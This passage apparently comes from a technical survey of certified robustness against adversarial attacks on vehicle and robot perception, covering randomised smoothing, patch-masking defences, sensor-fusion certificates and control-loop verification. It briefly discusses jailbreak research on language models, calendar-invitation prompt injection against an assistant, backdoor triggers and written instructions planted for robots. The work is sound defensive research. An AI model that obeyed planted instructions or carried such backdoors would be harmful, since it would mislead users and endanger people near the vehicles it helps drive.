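|---|---|---|
| Many-step attacks on images | Adversarial training with a search inside the loop | New principle |
| False LiDAR points | Checks on whether laser light passes through an object | New principle, which the frustum attack then defeated |
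| Attacks on defences that hide gradients | Adaptive tests and AutoAdvExBench | Changed test |
| Video injection at identity checks | A European specification that covers injection separately | Changed test |
| Calendar invitations with hidden instructions | More confirmation requests and filters in Google's assistant | Repaired product |
| DASH | Higher success rates against existing classifiers | Another success rate |

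The link between attack and repair is clearest in the Google case, although some of the protection might have been added anyway. Criminals had used video injection for years, and no single research paper can be credited with the defences against it.

TPatch and L-HAWK, which both describe triggered patches, propose sensor protection but don't test it. A follow-up study that tests a shielded motion sensor would now help drivers more than a third kind of trigger. Progress doesn't always need a new attack. The work of Wang, Xie and colleagues on sign memory came from testing older sticker attacks on commercial cars.

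### Is the field getting anywhere?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that research on attacks and defences is making real progress on language models. They note that even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to images, remains largely unsolved after a decade. That version at least had clear rules, since the attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and succeeded if the model gave a wrong label. They argue that the problems with language models are harder in three respects.

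Success is harder to define for attacks on language models, because "harmful" text has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Attacks are also harder to find, because text is discrete and a gradient search cannot adjust it smoothly, and people still discover attacks that software misses. Results are harder to evaluate because researchers often use another language model as the judge, which can make mistakes or be attacked itself. Companies also update closed models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

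Rando and colleagues also discuss four replies. The first is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. The second is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because some outputs are unacceptable in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The third is that several layers of protection may reduce the risk enough, and the fourth is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that both may hold for the average attack, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case and warn that complicated, secret systems are difficult to test.

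Nasr and colleagues' results support the complaint about evaluation, while the defences that held up in AutoDojo suggest that progress is possible where a defence restricts actions. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote the 2020 study, AutoAdvExBench, the work on twelve defences and the position paper, so much of the critical evidence is less independent than the number of papers implies. However, others can run the attacks to check whether the defences fail.

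The objection applies only partly to physical systems. It is much easier to judge whether a car missed a stop sign than whether a text is harmful, and a sticker's size can be measured. But nobody can list every object, light or sound that might mislead a car, and the software in commercial cars is as closed as any chatbot's. If the attack is a sign with written instructions for a robot, the possible text is also open-ended.

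As a remedy, Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether a paper exposes a real danger or studies a well-defined problem to gain understanding, and ask readers to judge it accordingly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had similarly distinguished defending against a real attacker from using robustness to measure progress in machine learning. By that standard, a precise comparison matters more for DASH than a realistic attacker, whereas a paper about stop signs needs tests with a car.

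### Testing an attack that has stages

A test of a two-stage attack needs four conditions: no attack, each stage alone, and both stages together. The TPatch tests included each stage alone, but the published L-HAWK tests did not include the laser without a patch.

The tester should repeat all four conditions without the defence, with the defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and with the defence against one who does. In an invented example, a backdoor triggered by traffic cones works in 90% of runs, and a filter on the training data lowers this to 20%. An attacker who has studied the filter then designs new poisoned images and gets back to 70%. A paper that reported only the first two figures would make the filter appear to reduce the attack's success rate by 70 points, when the reduction is only 20 points against an attacker who knows about the filter.

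The informed attacker has to rerun the whole chain after changing one stage. Poisoned images subtle enough to pass the filter might produce a backdoor that fails in poor light, in which case the filter helps even though it detects nothing. The attacker may also look for a substitute for the blocked stage, such as an ordinary sticker. Attackers can know more about some stages than others. Someone who buys the same car can study its camera for months without learning how the manufacturer screens its training data.

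A two-stage attack requires twelve tests, three versions of each of four conditions, and a third stage would double that to 24. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, so each test needs at least 100 runs, or 1,200 in total for a two-stage attack. Few groups have the resources to do that many on a road. They could run most of the conditions in a simulator and use the test track only for the complete attack by an informed attacker and for each of its stages alone.

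## Proving robustness when attacks are combined

Even 1,200 test runs show only that certain attacks failed. A certificate rules out every attack within a stated set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For an input *x* with the correct label *y*, it proves that

*F*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

Here *F* is the model and *A*(*x*) is the set of altered inputs the attacker could produce from *x*. Adversarial training gives no such proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when a model trained this way passes a test, the result shows only that one particular attack found no weakness.

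An exact method determines whether a successful attack exists within the set. In 2019, no exact method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. A conservative method either proves that no attack exists or is inconclusive, and it may be inconclusive even when the model is safe.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound:

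certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under any attack someone has tried

Nobody can directly measure the middle value, the true robust accuracy. A stronger adaptive attack lowers the upper bound on the right, and a better proof raises the lower bound on the left. All three values depend on the choice of *A*(*x*), and a hybrid attack can easily fall outside that set.

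### A radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing can give almost any classifier a certificate. The software adds random, normally distributed noise to every pixel, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the picture, and outputs the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change as long as the attacker's change *δ* has a Euclidean size below

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

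The Euclidean size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. *p*₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

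The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. If the attacker shifts the picture by *δ*, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Before the shift, the classifier gave the correct label to at least a share *p*₁ of the cloud. Many classifiers fit that description, so the proof looks for the one that does worst after the shift. This turns out to be a classifier that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. After the shift, it still gives the correct label with probability

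Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*)

The correct label stays in the majority if this exceeds ½, which happens when ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). With two labels, *p*₂ is 1 − *p*₁, and the general formula gives the same result.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the two probabilities are bounded by 0.9 and 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attack half that size could lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.74, and an attack of size 0.64 could lower it to 0.5.

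The software can only estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true probability could still be as low as 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 1.23 at this noise level. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, as the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show:

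| Noise | Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 5, on the scale from 0 to 255, to each of 1,000 pixel values. That is enough for faint digital noise but not for a sticker, which may change 1,000 pixel values by the full range. Such a change has a Euclidean size of √1,000, or about 32, some 50 times the radius. Cohen and colleagues also showed that better analysis cannot enlarge the radius if only the two probabilities are known, because some classifier consistent with them fails just outside it.

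### Two rounds of masks

A patch attack can change the pixels in one region by any amount but leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) bases its proof on the fact that the changes are confined to one region. The attacker knows the whole defence and may put any pattern in one square anywhere in the picture. The defender has to know an upper limit on the square's size. If a blank mask covers the whole patch, the result no longer depends on its pattern, so the proof needs no limit on what the pattern can be.

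The software doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries many masks. It slides a mask of width *m* across the picture in steps of *s* pixels. To make sure that some mask covers the whole of any patch of width *p*, the mask must satisfy

*m* ≥ *p* + *s* − 1

A patch 32 pixels square fills about 2% of a picture 224 pixels square. With six mask positions along each side, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The first mask covers columns 0 to 63, so it covers the full width of any patch that starts in column 32 or earlier. A patch that starts in column 33 extends past the first mask, but the second mask starts in that column and covers it. The same holds for the rows, so 36 masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

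The defence then works in two rounds:

1. The software classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, the software takes each copy with a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 results agree with the copy's label, it outputs that label. If no minority label passes, it outputs the majority label.

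To certify a picture, the developer takes the unaltered version and checks that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. Counting a mask paired with itself, there are 666 pairs. If all are correct, the defence can't output a wrong label for any patched version, because every route to one is closed:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and that copy gets the correct label.
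- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the correct label, which breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority label can't win by default, because the copy whose mask covers the patch then has a minority label, and this label passes the second round.

With a standard image model, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 83.9%, less than one point below the undefended model's. But the most accurate version is slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture in a test on 5,000 pictures. A car at 50 km/h travels over 9 metres in that time. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%.

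Certified accuracy also depends on the assumption that the patch is a single square. On 500 pictures, it fell from 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image to 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area. The certificate does not apply if the patch is larger than the defender's limit.

Later defences address some of these weaknesses. *PatchCURE* (2023) can save computation by applying the masks to features inside the network instead of to the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the proof to pictures with several labels, and *CertMask* (2025) aims for optimal mask coverage. A more basic problem is that PatchCleanser's certificate requires the unaltered picture and its correct label, so a developer can calculate it for a test set, but a car cannot calculate it for the sign ahead. *MRCert* (2026) aims to work after deployment, by certifying pictures that already contain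 a patch.

The most relevant result for vehicles comes from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). The original PatchCleanser method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of German traffic signs on two networks against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, because the networks had not learned to recognize partly covered signs. Training on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The test used 2,000 images, and each network was trained once.

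There may be a limit to how many traffic signs can be proven robust. A mask that hides the first digit of a 30 km/h sign leaves little to distinguish it from an 80 km/h sign. A patch over the digit would have the same effect, but the masks in the example above have four times the patch's area, so the proof can fail on signs that no permitted patch could disguise.

### Why separate proofs do not add up

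Suppose a model's score for "stop sign" exceeds its next-highest score by 1.0. The model keeps the correct label as long as this difference, called the decision margin, stays above zero. One proof shows that a patch can lower the margin by at most 0.7, and another that a sensor disturbance can lower it by at most 0.6.

| Attack | Largest loss | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patch alone | 0.7 | 0.3 |
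| Disturbance alone | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both, if the losses add up | 1.3 | −0.3 |

The model has a valid certificate against each attack alone, but it still fails when the two are combined. One certificate covers images with a patch and the other covers images with a perturbation, but neither covers images with both.

A developer might respond by requiring a margin above 1.3. This works only if both limits hold from any starting point, so that a patch lowers the margin by at most 0.7 even in a picture that is already disturbed. A limit calculated from the clean picture does not guarantee this. A patch triggered by blur may lower the margin by 0.1 in a sharp picture, and the blur alone may lower it by 0.1, but together they may lower it by 2.

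Randomised smoothing can cover combined attacks when the total change is small, because its proof holds whatever the source of the change. Suppose the certified L2 radius is 0.64. Two changes of size 0.4 on separate pixels have a combined size of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, so the certificate holds. If they affect the same pixels, their combined size can reach 0.8, which is outside the certified radius.

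Certified accuracy against a combined attack can't be calculated from the certified accuracies against each attack alone. If 60% of test pictures have a certificate against patches and 50% have one against blur, between 10% and 50% have both, and even those pictures may be vulnerable to a patch and blur applied together.

PatchCleanser's results show that a joint proof is harder even for two attacks of the same kind. It certified 63.2% of 500 pictures against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. The software must mask both patches at once, so the certificate has to check every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, that would mean 82,251 combinations per picture, instead of 666 for one patch.

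### Blur and stripes across the whole picture

A patch certificate assumes that every pixel outside the patch is unchanged, but the blur that activates TPatch changes pixels everywhere. A mask can still cover the patch, but the rest of the picture differs from the one the developer checked, so the first step of the proof fails.

A laser stripe is a less clear case. PatchCleanser's masks for arbitrary rectangles include some that span the whole picture, so they could cover a stripe up to two rows high in a picture of 224 rows. But a certificate for one region doesn't cover L-HAWK's combination of a stripe and a patch, both of which the attack needs, or the light that the laser scatters beyond the stripe.

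A developer can repair the proof for a single known blur. Suppose the blur spreads each pixel by up to 6 pixels in each direction. A patch 32 pixels wide then affects an area 44 pixels wide, and the rest of the picture matches a blurred version of the clean one. The developer can therefore blur the clean test picture, assume a patch 44 pixels wide, and check all pairs of masks as before. With six mask positions per side, the masks grow from 64 to 74 pixels wide. Fewer pictures would probably pass, since the classifier would have to recognise a blurred object behind larger masks.

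An attacker can vary the strength and direction of the blur continuously, but the developer can check only a finite number of blurs. To cover the blurs in between, a proof has to put an upper bound on how much the picture can change between two checked settings.

### Transformations that affect camera and LiDAR together

Turning a car by a few degrees changes so many pixels that no realistic Euclidean radius covers it, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. Proofs for such transformations therefore cover a range of that number. Brightness is an easy case because raising every pixel by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3, as long as no value leaves the valid range. The software can add random noise to the brightness setting instead of to each pixel, and the radius formula then applies to that setting. With noise of 0.2 and the probabilities from the earlier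 example, the label is certain to stay the same for brightness changes up to about 0.26.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified camera-LiDAR fusion systems against rotation of the car ahead and against changes in its distance. The same angle or distance determines both the camera image and the LiDAR points, so the proof covers both sensors together. No simple formula describes how a car looks to the two sensors as it turns, so *COMMIT* divided the range of angles into steps of 0.1°.

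For each step, the software adds noise to the picture and the points 1,000 times and records the detector's confidence each time. The smoothed detector reports the median. The proof replaces the median with a lower percentile to allow for positions between the steps:

guaranteed percentile = Φ(−√((*M*₁/*σ*₁)² + (*M*₂/*σ*₂)²))

*M*₁ is the largest Euclidean distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest checked angle, and *M*₂ is the same for the LiDAR points. *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the noise levels. Suppose *M*₁ is 0.10, *M*₂ is 0.15 and both noise levels are 0.25. The root is then √(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.72, and Φ(−0.72) is about 0.24. If the 24th percentile of the confidence is above the detection threshold at every checked angle, the detector can't miss the car at any angle in between. Unlike two separate certificates, this formula accounts for changes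 to both sensors at once.

The guarantee depends on Huang and colleagues' assumption, made without proof, that the two end positions differ the most within a very small range of angles. They plotted distances for randomly chosen ranges and found no contradiction, which makes the assumption plausible. The certificates also hold only with 95% confidence.

The tests covered four detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each transformation, using images of only 64 by 87 pixels. In the table, "detected" means that the confidence stays above 0.8, and "located" means that the reported box and the true one share more than half of their combined volume.

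| Detector | Sensors | Detected, rotation up to 30° | Located, rotation up to 30° | Detected, 10–15 m away | Located, 10–15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight certified results of 100% for detection and 53.2% for location under rotation, but these come from different detectors, and no system achieved both. They conclude that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models, and CLOCs, a fusion model, had the best results overall. But the camera-only detector had a better guarantee than CLOCs for detecting a rotated car, so the benefit of fusion depends on how a system combines its sensors.

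Smoothing can also make a detector worse. Under rotations up to 20°, the original CLOCs detected the car at every tested angle in all scenes, while the smoothed version did so in only half of them. At 30°, the smoothed version did better, with 50.0% compared with 3.2% for the original.

Cars turn and brake in ordinary driving as well as in attacks. The proof doesn't cover false LiDAR points, a projected picture or a deliberately misshapen traffic cone, so it doesn't apply to the fusion attacks described earlier.

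### Separate limits for each kind of input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker can make any change to a limited number of parts of each input. Each type of input has its own limit, such as 8 video frames and 8 audio frames. The defense repeatedly picks a small random sample from each input, runs the model on the samples, and outputs the most frequent answer. Most samples contain none of the altered parts, so the attacker can influence only some of the answers.

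In one test, the model had to recognise a speaker's emotion from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each sample contained 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker alters 8 video frames and 8 audio frames, a sample avoids the altered video frames with probability 0.68 and the altered audio frames with probability 0.90. It avoids both with probability 0.68 × 0.90, or 0.61, so the attacker can influence up to 39% of the samples' votes. In the worst case, the leading answer loses 39 percentage points and the runner-up gains them, so a certificate requires a lead of about 78 points.

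MMCert certified more than 40% of the test clips under these limits. An earlier method, which drew one sample from the combined video and audio frames, certified none. With 10 altered frames of each type, MMCert's certified accuracy also fell to zero. The formula then requires a lead of about 93 points, which the researchers could not establish with 100 samples. Even if all 100 votes agree, they guarantee the leading answer a probability of only about 0.91 at the required confidence level. More samples might therefore have produced some certificates.

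Eight audio frames are 0.01% of the recording, far less than an attacker would alter by playing a sound in the room. The limits are just as tight in the second test, where the software finds the road using a colour picture and a depth picture of 465,750 pixels each. It samples 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. By the same calculation, an attacker who changes about 30 pixels in each picture can influence half the votes, which makes a certificate impossible. A patch covering 2% of the colour picture would change more than 9,000 pixels. MMCert's proof combines the two inputs correctly, but at these settings it covers scattered pixel changes and not stickers.

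### From a network to a control loop

All the certificates so far concern a network's answer to one input. A vehicle is a loop, in which each decision changes the next picture:

next state = *D*(state, *K*(*F*(camera(state))))

The state might be a car's position and speed. The camera turns this state into an image, the network *F* processes the image, the controller *K* computes a command, and *D* describes how the vehicle moves. Verifying the loop means proving that no sequence of steps from a permitted starting state leads to an unsafe state, such as a collision.

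A robustness certificate for the network is neither necessary nor sufficient for the whole system to be safe. A car may recover after its network gets one camera image wrong, because the network gets the next one right. The car may also crash even when the network's outputs are all correct, if the controller brakes too late.

The camera is the hardest part to model, since no equation gives the exact picture for every position, type of weather and object in view. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, using a network that estimates from camera pictures how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. They ran the network on a representative set of pictures and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true position. They then replaced both the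 camera and the network with a table of the resulting probabilities, which made the control loop small enough for software to analyse.

This environment model assumes that the network will receive the same mix of pictures as in the data, and that the chance of an error depends only on the aircraft's current state. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of pictures and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that the network is wrong on any given five pictures is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But a pattern painted on the taxiway could appear in all five pictures and mislead the network every time. The analysis gives the risk from ordinary errors. To cover an attack, it would need a different table that lists the worst error the attacker can cause in each position.

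### The stages that no proof represents

Li and colleagues divide attacks on robots and vehicles into five layers: perception, reasoning, planning, action, and agents with memory and tools. The certificates described here cover only perception, and they represent some stages of a hybrid attack much better than others.

| Stage | What a proof can represent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A limited number of altered examples | Everyday objects as triggers, photographed from a moving car |
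| Printed patch | Any pattern within a region of known size | Changes elsewhere in the picture |
| Sound or laser trigger | The resulting blur or stripe, if someone can describe its full range | The signal itself, and its timing |
| False LiDAR points | A small number of altered points | Hundreds of points placed to match the camera |
| Foothold in a vehicle's network | Nothing useful, since the attacker can replace the whole picture | The entire stage |
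| Planted written instruction | The sign's pixels, as a patch | Whether the robot should obey the text |

Robustness proofs work best for printed patches. Because the proof holds for any pattern on the patch, it also covers the colour errors and noise from printing and photographing, so the developer doesn't have to model the digital-to-physical gap.

Poisoned training data cause a subtler problem, because a certificate for a finished model takes its parameters as given. Suppose a backdoored face recognition model is shown noisy copies of a picture of the attacker in sunglasses, and identifies the person as the employee in 95% of them. Randomised smoothing then certifies that the wrong name is stable. Proofs against poisoning do exist, and Wang and colleagues build on one for a method that trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

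No proof described here models the link between stages, such as a compromised computer reading the camera's settings to decide when to switch on a laser. Such a proof would need a single model of the network's security, the sensor's physics, the recognition software and the vehicle's movement. Until one exists, developers can block a stage by other means. For example, if the camera cryptographically signs each frame, an attacker on the data link can't insert a false picture unnoticed, and the certificate for the recognition software no longer has to cover that kind of attack.
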